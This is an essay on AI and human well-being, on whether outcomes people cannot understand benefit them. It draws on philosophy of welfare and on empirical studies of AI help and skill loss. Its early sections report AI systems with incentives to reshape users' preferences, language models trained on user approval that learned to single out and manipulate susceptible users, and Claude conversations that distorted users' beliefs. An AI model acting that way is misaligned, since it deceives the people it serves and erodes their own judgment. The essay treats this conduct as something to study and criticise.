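In the standard model, a reward function R scores every step the AI takes, and the AI tries to maximise the total. Carroll and colleagues replace R with a family of functions R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ. The same person may score the same step differently at different times, so someone has to decide which scores count.

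Suppose an AI is scored by the preferences Bob has at each moment. Bob does not want it to feed him conspiracy theories, so he scores the first one at −100. But that one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, the AI breaks even after two steps and is 100 ahead after three. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple settings with two possible reward functions and a one-way change between them. If the person's average score after the change can be higher than any she could reach without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to change her.

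Using only the preferences Bob had at the start protects him if he starts out sensible, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI will keep him that way and change him back if he recovers. Relying on initial preferences can also make someone miserable. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An AI that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

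Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI. Scoring everything by the person's final preferences gives the AI even more freedom to manipulate her. Considering only the next step does not stop it from serving clickbait, which is rewarded immediately but reduces trust later. If the AI uses the preferences she would have developed without it, it cannot help her improve on them and may still influence her badly. Choosing one privileged set of preferences, as in the proposal called coherent extrapolated volition, leaves open which set is right.

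Their most cautious proposal allows the AI to act only in ways that the person would rate at least as highly as doing nothing, in every state of mind she could reach. From these policies, the AI picks one that can't be improved for some of her possible selves without making things worse for others. But doing nothing is often the only policy that qualifies, as in Bob's case. All eight objectives fail in some cases, even though the model assumes that the AI knows exactly what people want and how their wants will change.

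Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues later trained language models on approval from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly.

### Approval at the time and regret afterwards

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They looked for conversations that might lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More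 than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, though that is a generous test with only four levels.

Severe cases were rare, which Anthropic estimates at about 1 conversation in 1,300 for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Milder cases were much more common, and about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one of the three. Users mostly asked for this. They wanted Claude to tell them whether they were in the wrong or to write their message to an ex-partner, and they usually accepted its response.

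Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got more approval than average, but approval fell below average when there were signs that users had actually acted against their values or adopted judgments that were not their own. Some had sent messages Claude drafted and then written things like "it wasn't me". Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings.

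This is weaker evidence about later endorsement than it first appears. The researchers did not follow the same people over time, and each rating covers a whole conversation, without showing how the user would have rated a different answer. The researchers also used expressions of regret to help identify people who had acted against their values, so those people's lower satisfaction is unsurprising. The study does show that people can approve of an exchange that others very like them come to regret.

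The false beliefs matter more for people who cannot follow what an AI does. Someone who sends a terrible message usually finds out that it was terrible, but someone who comes to believe that her family is spying on her may never learn that they aren't, and may keep thanking the AI for warning her. Her later endorsement would not show that she had benefited, because she would be no better informed by then. She presumably wants her beliefs about her family to be true, so on Parfit's theory she is worse off even if she gives the AI a thumbs up.

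Companies often train AI systems using a *preference model*, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt an AI into taking over a user's judgment, generated 32 answers to each, and had a standard preference model pick the best. The answers it picked were about as likely as the average answer to take over the user's judgment. So the model did not strongly favor such answers, as the raw ratings might suggest it would, but it did not discourage them either.

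### What the four cases look like now

In the Medicine case, people's actual preferences are enough to show that the outcome benefits them. They wanted to be well, they are well, and they know it. A few may also have wanted to understand their treatment. They have lost something, but most would gladly accept the trade.

In the Institutions case, the new order benefits people so far as it gives them what they already want, such as safety and time with their children. They may also want their society to be fair. Unlike wanting "whatever is good for me", this desire isn't circular, because what they want doesn't define fairness. It can be fulfilled without their knowing, provided they have enough of an idea of fairness for the new order to satisfy it. If they lack even that, only a fully informed version of a person could want the arrangement on her behalf, and this is where the doubts about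 appealing to an informed self are strongest. The informed self would need concepts and perhaps mental powers that no human has, and whether she favored or opposed the new order might depend on how she acquired them. People's contentment with the order after twenty years wouldn't settle whether it benefits them, since by then it would have shaped what they want.

In the Unseen benefit case, people have no desire for the thing they receive, so on the actual-preference view it does them no good. Railton's formula, read literally, implies the same, because the informed self cannot sensibly want Ana to want or seek something she is unable to conceive. On a looser reading, the informed self might want Ana to *have* it, and then it would benefit her. But the informed self is supposed to judge as someone about to live Ana's life with Ana's mind, so she may not see the point of having it.

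The Decline case resembles an example from Carroll and colleagues. Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, for the sake of her health. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order her a burger. Counting only her present wants favors ordering the burger, but it would also reward an AI that had talked her out of worrying about her health. Parfit's theory gives her past wants some weight. Under Railton's theory, what counts is what a fully informed Alice would want her to want now, so her old request matters only if the informed Alice still finds some value in it. The informed Alice would at least know whether she had changed her mind on her own or under the AI's influence, and that might well matter to her.

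If the decline takes generations, carrying out the earlier aims does not fulfil any past wish of the people now alive. Their ancestors might still benefit if, as Parfit thinks, a person's life can go better or worse depending on what happens after her death. An AI that kept to the earlier aims could then benefit the dead while making the living worse off.

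## Whether something can be good for a person who cannot care about it

Ana's informed self might want her to have something that Ana could never care about. Many philosophers think such a thing couldn't be good for Ana. The best-known statement of this idea is in Railton's *Facts and Values*, another paper from 1986. He wrote that what is good in itself for a person must connect with something she would find at least somewhat compelling or attractive if she were rational and aware. Supposing otherwise, he wrote, would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Philosophers call this requirement the *resonance constraint*. Railton did not think it held for every kind of value judgment, so it leaves open whether an act can be morally wrong for someone who doesn't care about morality.

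Fanciullo's *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* describes a woman whose job is tedious, whose family manipulates her and whose religion shames her. It would be strange to insist that all three are good for her just because work, family and religion are good for people.

Velleman (1991) points out in *Well-Being and Time* that the constraint applies only to what is good in itself. Something a person cannot comprehend can still be good for her as a means to something else. For example, people can benefit from water made clean by chlorine without caring about chlorine.

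### How much connection is enough?

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended one of the strictest versions, the endorsement constraint, which holds that no part of a person's life makes it better for her unless she endorses it. Making an atheist pray would then do her no good, even if prayer is valuable. Dworkin also did not count endorsement gained by weakening her ability to think critically about the change, which would rule out much of the approval an AI could manufacture.

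Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, sets a weaker requirement. On her view, something a person knows about is good for her only if she responds to it positively or has a lasting positive attitude towards it. If she doesn't know about it, it must be true that she would respond positively if she did, with everything else about her unchanged. Hawkins gives the example of Samia, a newspaper writer who gets no pleasure from writing, feels drained by it and sees no value in it beyond the pay. Hawkins concludes that writing is not good in itself for Samia now. Her account therefore allows for benefits that people never notice, as long as they could appreciate them without a change in their psychology.

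Connie Rosati allows the person to change more. In *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996), she asks what someone under improved conditions, such as having more information, would care about for her actual self. Rosati also requires that the person as she ordinarily is, when calm and thinking clearly, would care about what she would want under those conditions. This second requirement is meant to explain why some better-informed person's wants should matter to Ana.

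Velleman's own version, the capacity-to-care condition, is the least demanding. He thinks something can be good in itself for a being only if that being has "the bare capacity, the equipment" to care about it under at least some conditions.

The order is only rough, since a person might endorse something that her informed self would reject. The four conditions are also only necessary, so meeting them does not show that a thing is good for anyone. People can care about almost anything, including things that ruin their lives.

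### Velleman's cow

Velleman used his condition to argue that a cow's life as a whole has no value for the cow. He began with human lives. Suppose a couple have ten bad years. In one version they work through their problems and end up happy together, and in another they divorce and are just as happy with new partners. Each day could be as good in one version as in the other. Velleman still prefers the life in which the marriage recovers, because the bad years then contribute to the couple's later happiness instead of being wasted. If he is right, we cannot work out how well a life goes just by adding up its moments, because it also depends on what the moments mean together.

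Velleman assumes that a cow, unlike a person, has no conception of itself as something that lasts through time. It therefore can't conceive of a sequence of moments in its life, and it can't care about what it can't conceive. By the capacity-to-care condition, no such sequence, including its whole life, is good or bad in itself for the cow. The cow can be doing well or badly at a given moment, but its good and bad moments do not add up to anything, "not even to zero".

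Velleman infers that death cannot harm a cow, because a dead cow is not badly off at any moment and its life as a whole had no value that an early death could reduce.

Two moments worth +3 each are worth +6 together only if the second adds as much as it would have been worth alone. A second egg roll is usually worth less to someone who has just eaten one, and nothing in the cow's outlook determines whether the same is true of its good moments. Velleman grants that simple addition is convenient but thinks this is no reason to believe it is correct.

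In *Is Death Bad for a Cow?*, Bradley replies to Velleman by comparing two possible futures for a cow. In one, people torture the cow constantly until it dies, and in the other it is happy and free. The happy future has better moments, but on Velleman's view it is no better for the cow than the other, which Bradley thinks cannot be right.

A defender of Velleman could say that a kind farmer still has a reason to choose the happy future, because it is better for the cow at every moment. But most choices make some moments better and others worse. A vaccination hurts a calf for a second and may spare it weeks of illness, yet on Velleman's view there is no fact about whether the calf gains overall. This seems even harder to believe than his conclusion about death.

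### What the parts add up to

Bradley thinks the condition contains some truth and tries to save it. He distinguishes two ways something can be good in itself. The happiness of a school class is good only because each child's happiness is good, so its value is *reducible* to the value of its parts. The value of a story of redemption is not reducible in this way, because it depends on how an early misfortune, the efforts to overcome it and the final success fit together.

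Bradley suggests that perhaps something can be good for a being that cannot care about it, unless its value for that being is irreducible. A class can be happy although it cannot care about anything, and even if each child cares only about himself. Similarly, a cow's life can be good because its moments are good, but it cannot be good as a story if Velleman is right about the cow's mind.

Velleman had considered a similar repair and called it unstable. Saying how a cow's good moments combine is a further judgment about what is good for the cow. If the cow's ability to care limits what we can say about single moments, it is unclear why it should not also limit what we can say about combinations of them. Velleman also thinks that what is good for a creature must be grounded in that creature's point of view, and the cow has no view about how its moments combine.

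These objections are stronger against exact totals than against rough comparisons. The cow's outlook may not determine whether two good moments are worth 5, 6 or 7 together, but a method of combining them that made torture as good as happiness would disregard everything the cow cares about. Bradley similarly denies that all ways of combining good and bad moments are equally arbitrary. His repair leaves some close comparisons unresolved, but it gives the right answer about the torture and the vaccination.

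### Not understanding and not being able to care

Bradley also discusses Ruth Cigman, a philosopher who held that death is a misfortune only for beings that grasp what death is. She thought they must understand it as closing off a possible future forever, or have grasped that idea and rejected it in favour of immortality. Bradley notes that this would mean death is not at all bad for a baby or a toddler. He concludes that something can be bad for someone who cannot understand why it is bad.

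The capacity-to-care condition allows an outcome to be good for someone who doesn't understand it. A toddler with an ear infection doesn't know what antibiotics are or why it matters to be well, but he cares a great deal about the earache. Someone who has never heard music can't want to hear a string quartet, but she may love the first one she hears without knowing what makes it good. The music can be good for her even though she didn't know about it beforehand and can't explain it afterwards. The condition excludes the music only if she could never respond to it at all.

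A lot then depends on what Velleman means by "some conditions or other". He says a cow could care about its life as a whole only under conditions that turned it into something other than a cow. A human baby can't think about his life as a whole either, but he will probably learn to, and he will still be the same person when he does. People who lack a concept that an AI uses may be like the baby or like the cow. They have the capacity in the relevant sense if a good teacher and ten years of study would give them the concept, but probably not if they would need a new kind of brain. Velleman's condition gives no clear answer about cases in between, such as a memory implant that lets someone follow an argument a thousand times longer than anyone can follow now.

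### The newborn test

Newborns are also a problem for the stricter versions of the constraint. In *Sophisticated Theories of Welfare* (2016), Lin considers theories on which a person benefits only by using a fairly advanced mental ability, such as believing that things are valuable. Newborns have no such ability, yet they can plainly do well or badly. Defenders usually reply that their theories are about adults.

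Lin replies with the case of a baby growing up. Suppose that hedonism is true of him at first, and that his pleasant days score 40 each on the scale used for Ana and Bea. At some point he becomes able to value things, but for a while he doesn't value anything. If the adult theory applies to him as soon as he has this ability, his daily score falls from 40 to zero at best, although his days feel the same as before. Lin finds it implausible that merely gaining an ability could make him so much worse off, and concludes that the theory is false of adults too. *Against Welfare Subjectivism* (Lin 2017) applies the newborn test to nearly every existing theory on which what is good for people depends on their favourable attitudes to it.

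One response is to fit the constraint to each kind of being. *In defence of welfare subjectivism*, a draft reply to Lin, proposes that a person's well-being depends on her judgments about what is good or bad for her, or on her desires if she is unable to make such judgments. This theory doesn't require anyone to make judgments she can't make, but it still switches from desires to judgments at some point in a baby's development, and Lin's argument is aimed at that switch.

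If pleasure still counts after the baby learns to value things, but only half as much, his score falls from 40 to 20. This drop is smaller but no easier to explain. If pleasure keeps its full weight and valuing gives him new ways to benefit, his score doesn't fall at all. But then an adult can benefit from things she does not value, which contradicts the strict theory.

An adult who enjoyed only milk and warmth would be missing a great deal, and someone could also accept the drop for that reason. But missing out on something better is not the same as becoming worse off than before. Lin's argument therefore seems strong against theories on which nothing can benefit a person who is able to make value judgments until she makes them. It does not count against the capacity-to-care condition, because newborns can care about milk and warmth.

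### Feeling instead of judgment

Fanciullo tries to keep what is attractive in Railton's idea while avoiding its problem with babies. Under his *engagement constraint*, something is good in itself for a person only if having it involves some positive feeling connected with it. Babies, cats and dogs have such feelings. The person doesn't have to value the thing, so someone who doesn't value friendship may still benefit from her friends if she enjoys their company and is fond of them.

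Being motivated to do something is not enough to make doing it good for a person. Fanciullo borrows an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn of a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees that is off. The man doesn't want to hear anything and sees nothing good about turning the radios on. He gets what he "wants" whenever he turns one on, but it is hard to believe that this does him any good.

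Hedonists can accept the engagement constraint without changing their view, at least if they think of pleasure as a feeling. Objective-list theorists have to check whether each item on their lists satisfies it. They would have to remove knowledge that interests nobody and religious observance that brings only shame, but they could keep friendship and play. Fanciullo cites a list by Guy Fletcher that seems to satisfy the constraint: achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue.

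Alwood thinks that people use "resonance" for several different ideas. It may mean that a person's good must fit her, that she must not be alienated from it, that she must not be indifferent to it, or that she has authority over what it is. He rejects the demand that she not be alienated. His example is John, who believes that nothing benefits him unless it brings him closer to God, and so denies that he benefits from getting the ordinary things he wants. If the preference-satisfaction view is true, John is wrong about this and benefits anyway. People can be just as stubbornly wrong under any other theory, so every theory has to allow that someone might be alienated from his own good.

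Alwood accepts the resonance requirement, that a benefit must not leave a person cold, but argues that it also counts against the preference-satisfaction views that its proponents tend to favour. These philosophers tend to object that objective lists ignore people's attitudes, but a fulfilled desire can also leave someone cold, as in Parfit's example of the stranger's recovery.

If feeling is what matters, people can clearly benefit from things they do not understand, since they can enjoy a quartet or a friend without understanding either. However, this view means accepting the experience requirement that hedonists rely on. Fanciullo and Alwood are willing to accept it, but Hawkins is not.

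### Wanting something for someone's sake

In *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002), Stephen Darwall argued that to be good for a person is to be something one should want for her, for her own sake, insofar as one cares about her. A woman in a deep depression may think she deserves nothing and want nothing for herself. A friend who cares about her still has reason to want her to recover, so on Darwall's account recovery is good for her. Anyone who cared about the calf would likewise want it vaccinated, regardless of what the calf can conceive of.

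This can look circular, because caring about someone seems to mean wanting what is good for her. Darwall answers that caring is a familiar attitude, closely related to sympathy, which we can recognise without first defining a person's good.

A harder problem is that people who love someone can want the wrong things for her. A father may want his daughter to play the piano for her own sake, even though she gets nothing from it and never will. On Darwall's account, piano lessons are good for her only if her father *should* want them for her, but the account alone doesn't settle whether he should. The resonance constraint is one proposal about when he should. Hawkins lists Darwall among several philosophers drawn to the idea that valuable things improve a person's life only if she has some positive attitude towards them.

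Darwall's account is still useful for thinking about a helper far more capable than the person it helps, because it requires the helper to want the outcome for that person's sake. If an AI brought about something magnificent that used people as material, and wanted it for the sake of beauty or knowledge, that would give no reason to call it good for them.

### Applying the constraint to the four cases

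People in the Medicine case meet every version of the requirement that a person be able to care about what is good for them. They endorse being well, enjoy it, and would still care about it however much they learned. They can't understand the treatment, but that doesn't matter because it is only a means to being well.

The Unseen benefit case fails most versions of the requirement. People do not endorse the benefit and feel nothing about it. It also fails Hawkins's test, which allows for benefits that people don't know about, because these people would not see the thing as a gain even if someone pointed it out. Under Rosati's ideal conditions they might care about it, but it is doubtful that their ordinary selves would care what those idealized selves wanted. Only Velleman's condition leaves much room for the benefit, since it does not rule the thing out if people could come to care about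 it by learning something new. But the condition gives no reason to think the thing is good for them, and Darwall's account doesn't obviously supply one. An owner may be proud to see his dog's name on a roll of honour, but it is hard to see why he should want it there for the dog's sake.

In the Decline case, people can no longer understand their old aims, but they may still be able to care about what those aims would achieve. If they once told the AI to keep the rivers clean, they can still enjoy a swim even though they can no longer follow the chemistry. If the aim was to settle mathematical questions that now mean nothing to them, Hawkins would say that the answers are not good for them now. Velleman thinks that a person has interests at each moment and also interests in her life as a whole, and that neither kind automatically overrides the other. Finishing what she started could therefore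 be good for her life even if it does nothing for her today. Whether it still counts once she can no longer think about her life as a whole is disputed. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser, writing about dementia, gives priority to a patient's present interests.

The Institutions case is a good test of Bradley's repair because its people lack the concepts needed to judge the new order as a whole. Suppose the order gives Ana a garden, safe streets, quick decisions in disputes, and a school her children like. She can care about each of these. To the extent that the order is good for her because of them, she doesn't need to grasp how it fits together, just as the cow doesn't need to grasp its life. This is true even if the order works through ten thousand small improvements that nobody could survey.

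Ana is also better able than the cow to judge combinations of the parts. She can say, for example, whether she would give up half the garden for a shorter walk to school. Velleman's objection that a creature may have no view about combinations is therefore weaker here, although Ana can compare only a few things at a time and the AI would have to work out the rest.

But the fairness of the order may not break down into parts like these. Suppose two societies give Ana the same garden, streets, courts and school, and everyone else's circumstances are the same too. In one, the AI assigned everything according to a principle of justice. In the other, it drew lots and happened to get the same result. If the just society is still better *for Ana*, its extra value for her is irreducible, so on Bradley's version she must be able to care about it.

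Ana may well be able to care about the principle. People with no notion of probability could learn what makes an insurance premium fair, and many of them would mind if they found out that theirs was not. They have this capacity even if nobody ever teaches them. A general wish for fairness is also enough for the outcome to be good for her, provided that the principle is a better account of what she already cares about, such as not being cheated and not living at her neighbours' expense. It is not enough if the AI has given the name "fairness" to something that no human could see the point of. The society might then be better in some other way, but not better for Ana.

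The condition also applies to harms. If the new order contained an injustice that no human could ever come to care about, and that affected nothing they do care about, the injustice would not be bad for them. Most of what people fear from an unjust society, such as poverty, humiliation and having no say, could still be bad for them because they can care about it very much.

Under Bradley's version, therefore, when an AI tells people that an arrangement is good for them in ways they cannot judge, they can ask it to point to parts of the arrangement that they care about or could learn to care about. They can also ask it to try to teach them the missing concept, and see whether they come to care. If neither would be possible even with unlimited time and patience, on this view the arrangement is not good in itself for them, however much the AI knows.

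## Understanding and self-direction as parts of a good life

Bea could enjoy, want and care about everything an AI does for her and still be worse off in one respect if she no longer understood or ran her own affairs. This can be true on objective-list views, because understanding and self-direction may be on the list. It can also be true on *perfectionism*, the view that a good life develops and exercises distinctively human capacities such as reason and will. On either view, people can lose something valuable through an outcome that benefits them overall.

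In principle, a list of goods that ignores people's attitudes allows for the Unseen benefit case. But the goods that philosophers usually list are hard to provide in secret. Parfit's examples, quoted in Badhwar's *Objectivity and Subjectivity in Theories of Well-being*, include knowledge, rational activity and the development of one's abilities, and an AI can't make Bea knowledgeable without her noticing anything.

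### Knowing, achieving and deciding

The philosopher Thomas Hurka, in *The Best Things in Life* (2011), holds that knowledge is worth more when it explains more. The number of pebbles on a beach explains almost nothing else, but the law of gravity explains the tides, the planets' orbits and falling apples. By this measure, a person who gets a thousand correct answers from an AI gains little of the more valuable knowledge if she can't see how the answers connect.

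Hurka presented his earlier book *Perfectionism* (1993) as an account of good lives rather than of well-being, so a sceptic could say that understanding makes Bea more admirable but no better off. Badhwar disagrees. She defines well-being as happiness in a worthwhile life, and thinks a worthwhile life requires thinking for oneself and seeking the truth about important matters. In her theory, other good things add to a person's well-being only if that person enjoys or values them, which avoids much of the worry about alienation. Nor does she require anyone to understand everything. A patient can understand what matters in her life without knowing any pharmacology, but people who can't judge how their society treats them lack something more central to a worthwhile life.

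Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) makes understanding part of the definition of achievement. She argues that an achievement is a difficult process that competently causes some product. Difficulty depends on effort, and competence requires enough justified true beliefs about how one's actions cause the product. Someone who spends an exhausting year following an AI's laboratory instructions without knowing what they are for may produce a vaccine, but on Bradford's account the vaccine is not their achievement. Bradford thinks achievements are valuable because they exercise the will and reason, so even a difficult activity with a worthless product can have some value.

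Sen separates a person's well-being from her *agency*, her pursuit of whatever goals she has reason to value. Someone who devotes her life to her country's independence may succeed as an agent and ruin her health. Sen also distinguishes control from effective freedom. If a government drains the swamps where malarial mosquitoes breed, people get the malaria-free life they would have chosen, although none of them controls the drainage. An AI that cures people gives them effective freedom in the same way. Whether people gain effective freedom in the Institutions case is less clear, because it is hard to say what they would choose when they lack the concepts to compare the options.

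### What Bea gains and loses

Suppose Bea runs an orchard. An AI takes over the pruning, spraying and selling, and all sixteen of her waking hours become mildly pleasant, each rated +3. Her daily total on the hedonist's scale rises from 30 to 48. An objective-list theorist counts that gain of 18 but subtracts three losses: Bea no longer knows why the trees do well, the harvest is no longer her achievement, and she no longer decides what to plant. If these losses add up to more than 18 points a day, the AI has made her worse off on this view.

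Nobody has a good method for setting those numbers, but some comparisons are easy. If Bea had a painful disease and an AI cured it in a way nobody could understand, the relief would far outweigh any loss of understanding. The medical researcher who had spent thirty years on the disease would lose more, though she too should want patients to get the cure.

The loss is decisive when doing the thing was the point. If an AI completes Bea's crossword for her, the completed crossword is no use to her. Losses that are minor one at a time can also become decisive together. Suppose Bea can hand over up to a hundred decisions and gains 2 points from each. She loses only 0.05 points on the first, because she still makes the other ninety-nine. She loses 0.10 on the second, and so on up to 5 on the last. She does best to stop at about forty, when she is 39 points ahead. If she hands over all hundred,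 she gains 200 points and loses 252.5. An AI would recommend handing over all hundred if it assumed she lost as little on every decision as on the first.

Losing control of one's life altogether is plausibly a very large loss. The stronger claim, that no amount of comfort or health could make up for it, is hard to accept because most people would give up a great deal of control to be spared constant agony.

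### Answers without reasons

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys meat but realises that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. If the friend is right, Eleanor may now *know that* it is wrong, but she doesn't *understand why*.

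For Hills, understanding why is a set of abilities. Someone who understands why can follow an explanation and give one in her own words. She can draw the conclusion from the reasons herself, and do the same in similar cases where the reasons differ slightly. Eleanor can't do this, so if someone offers her oysters or lab-grown meat, she has to ask her friend again.

Hills thinks we need moral understanding in order to justify ourselves to others and to do the right thing for the right reasons. Critics reply that a person who cares about doing right should trust whoever is most likely to know what is right. They argue that Eleanor's friend may save her from a serious wrong, and that it would be self-indulgent for Eleanor to refuse that help just to keep her own reasoning pure. On Hills's view, people can still listen to their friends, treating what they say as advice to think about rather than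 simply adopting it.

In the Medicine case, people lose little by knowing only that the treatment works. In the Institutions case, even if an AI correctly told people that the new order was fair, they couldn't explain to a neighbour why it was fair that she lost her house, or settle a new dispute by the same principle. They also might not notice if circumstances changed and the rules became unfair.

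They also can't check whether the AI has been fair in the past, the way patients can check whether a medical AI has cured people. They could test it on simpler disputes they understand, but success there is only indirect evidence of how fairly it handles the ones they don't.

### What a person is able to do and be

Sen and Nussbaum developed the *capability approach*, which judges how people are doing by what they are really able to do and be. They call the things a person does or is "functionings", and her capabilities are the functionings open to her. In Sen's example, someone who fasts and someone who starves may be equally hungry, but only the one who fasts could have eaten.

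*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) builds a formal model of AI assistance on this approach. A person has resources *x*, personal characteristics *c* and social conditions *s*, and she chooses a way *f* of using what she has. The result is a set of functionings, *b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*). For an older woman to read a library book, there must be a library she can reach, she must be able to see and read, and she must choose to go. Her freedom, *Q*, is the set of all combinations of functionings she could achieve.

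Some of those combinations also give her at least a minimum level of every basic capability. London and Heidari call these combinations her *real freedom*, *Q*\*. They use Nussbaum's list of ten basic capabilities, which includes bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment. Everyone is entitled to these minimums, whatever their idea of a good life.

The model also includes the person's own considered values. It scores a life separately on each thing she values, without converting the scores to a common scale. One life is better than another only if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Her best available lives are those that no other available life beats.

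London and Heidari hold that an AI's effect on a person is morally permissible only if it meets two conditions. She must still have at least one life open to her that meets all the basic minimums. And for each of the best lives open to her before, she must still have one that is at least as good by her own values.

Help must do more than this to count as *meaningful* benefit. It must improve either a person's real freedom, measured by the basic capabilities, or the best lives available to her, measured by her own values. A smart speaker that saves someone from reaching for her phone usually does neither, so its benefit is only "weak".

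Suppose Bea values comfort and running her orchard, and her best available life scores 5 on each. An AI replaces it with a life that scores 9 for comfort and 2 for running the orchard. This breaks the second condition because 2 is less than 5, and even a comfort score of 900 would not change that. In this model, a loss of self-direction can be decisive if the person values self-direction and the AI removes the option.

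If the AI offers Bea the comfortable life but leaves the old one open, it meets the condition. But the offer is not meaningful under the formula for improving her best lives, since a 9 and a 2 do not beat two 5s. In their verbal explanation, London and Heidari say it is enough to add a new way of carrying out her life plan without reducing the others. This version seems better, because a new option can be valuable even if it isn't better in every way.

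The approach also gives a reason to doubt the order in the Institutions case, whether or not people are content. Nussbaum's idea of control over one's environment includes taking an effective part in political decisions, and people who can't judge the order can hardly vote on it effectively.

The model is less useful for the Decline case because it deals only with competent adults and assumes that their values stay the same. It also bases the minimums partly on a person's characteristics, since some profound disabilities make the usual levels impossible to reach. Taken literally, this means an AI could make the minimums easier to meet by letting people's abilities decline. One fix would be to base the minimums on the abilities people had before the AI took over.

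### When the machine does it better

John Danaher and Sven Nyholm, in *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021), argue that automation can produce good results that are nobody's achievement. They compare this to the "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes harm and no person is clearly to blame. A chemist who used to design drugs may now just approve an AI's designs. The drugs may be better than hers, but she can take less credit for them.

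People may still achieve some things by directing the work instead of doing it themselves, as a film director does without operating the camera. But a director knows what she wants from each scene and can tell whether she got it, so someone who asks an AI for "a good film" and accepts whatever it produces has not directed it.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom imagines the extreme case, in which technology can do everything better than people can. He distinguishes *shallow redundancy*, in which nobody needs to work for a living, from *deep redundancy*, in which most other effort is unnecessary too. For example, a drug could keep people as fit as exercise does, and a machine might bring up children better than their parents. Bostrom thinks such lives could still be good in many ways, with pleasure, rich experiences and activities done for their own sake. People could also set themselves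 artificial purposes, and would still have ties to other people and to traditions.

Games are the clearest example of an artificial purpose. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A machine can put a golf ball in the hole, but it can't play Bea's round of golf for her. Computers have beaten the best human players at chess for decades, and people still play it. Hurka argues that games are valuable because they are difficult, and on Bradford's account winning one can be an achievement.

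Relationships also create things that only a particular person can do. If Bea's grandmother wants Bea to visit, a robot can't take her place, even if it is more entertaining. Bea could also keep one row of apple trees for herself and forbid the AI to touch it. She would have to understand those trees to look after them, so she would keep some understanding as well as some achievement.

These are good answers to the worry that people would have nothing worthwhile to do, but weaker answers to the loss of self-direction. Bea could be an excellent golfer, a loving granddaughter and an expert on one row of trees while knowing nothing about how the AI runs her town. Also, if the product of an achievement matters as well as the effort, a beautiful game of chess is a poor replacement for finding a cure.

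### What people lose when AI does the work

Several experiments bear on whether people lose understanding when AI works for them. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

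Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The four who had it write everything averaged 39%, and another four who kept asking it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, and two who generated code and then asked about it averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have learned more whichever approach they used. People also took the quiz right after the tasks, and Anthropic notes that it may not predict long-term skill.

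In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) report a larger trial that tested the design of the assistant. Nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot, another with an AI tutor that gave hints instead of answers, and a third without AI. The chatbot raised practice grades by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%. When the students later worked without AI, those who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than the group that had practised without it. The tutor largely avoided this harm.

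Even fifteen minutes of AI help may affect how people perform without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems, some with an AI that already had the solutions, and then removed the AI without warning. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems. Weak students could pass that test more easily with AI, so more of them may have stayed in the AI group. A second experiment with 585 people used a pretest instead, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so some people may have stopped trying once they lost the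 AI.

AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), one study session without AI raised students' test scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI increased that gain by about a quarter. The students took the tests without AI, and the advantage was still there a week later. However, students with AI access were more likely to break the rules on the first test, which makes the immediate result harder to interpret. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports that a system designed for teaching produced immediate gains about half a standard deviation larger than those from a plain assistant, although the estimate is imprecise.

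It is hard to tell from the work people do with AI whether they are learning. In the logic-puzzle study *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. The scores of those who asked for help overstated, while they were using AI, what they could do alone. Participants chose whether to ask, so the AI may not have caused the whole difference. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 competitive programmers, notes that two people can produce the same work with AI even if one is practising with it and the other is letting it replace practice.

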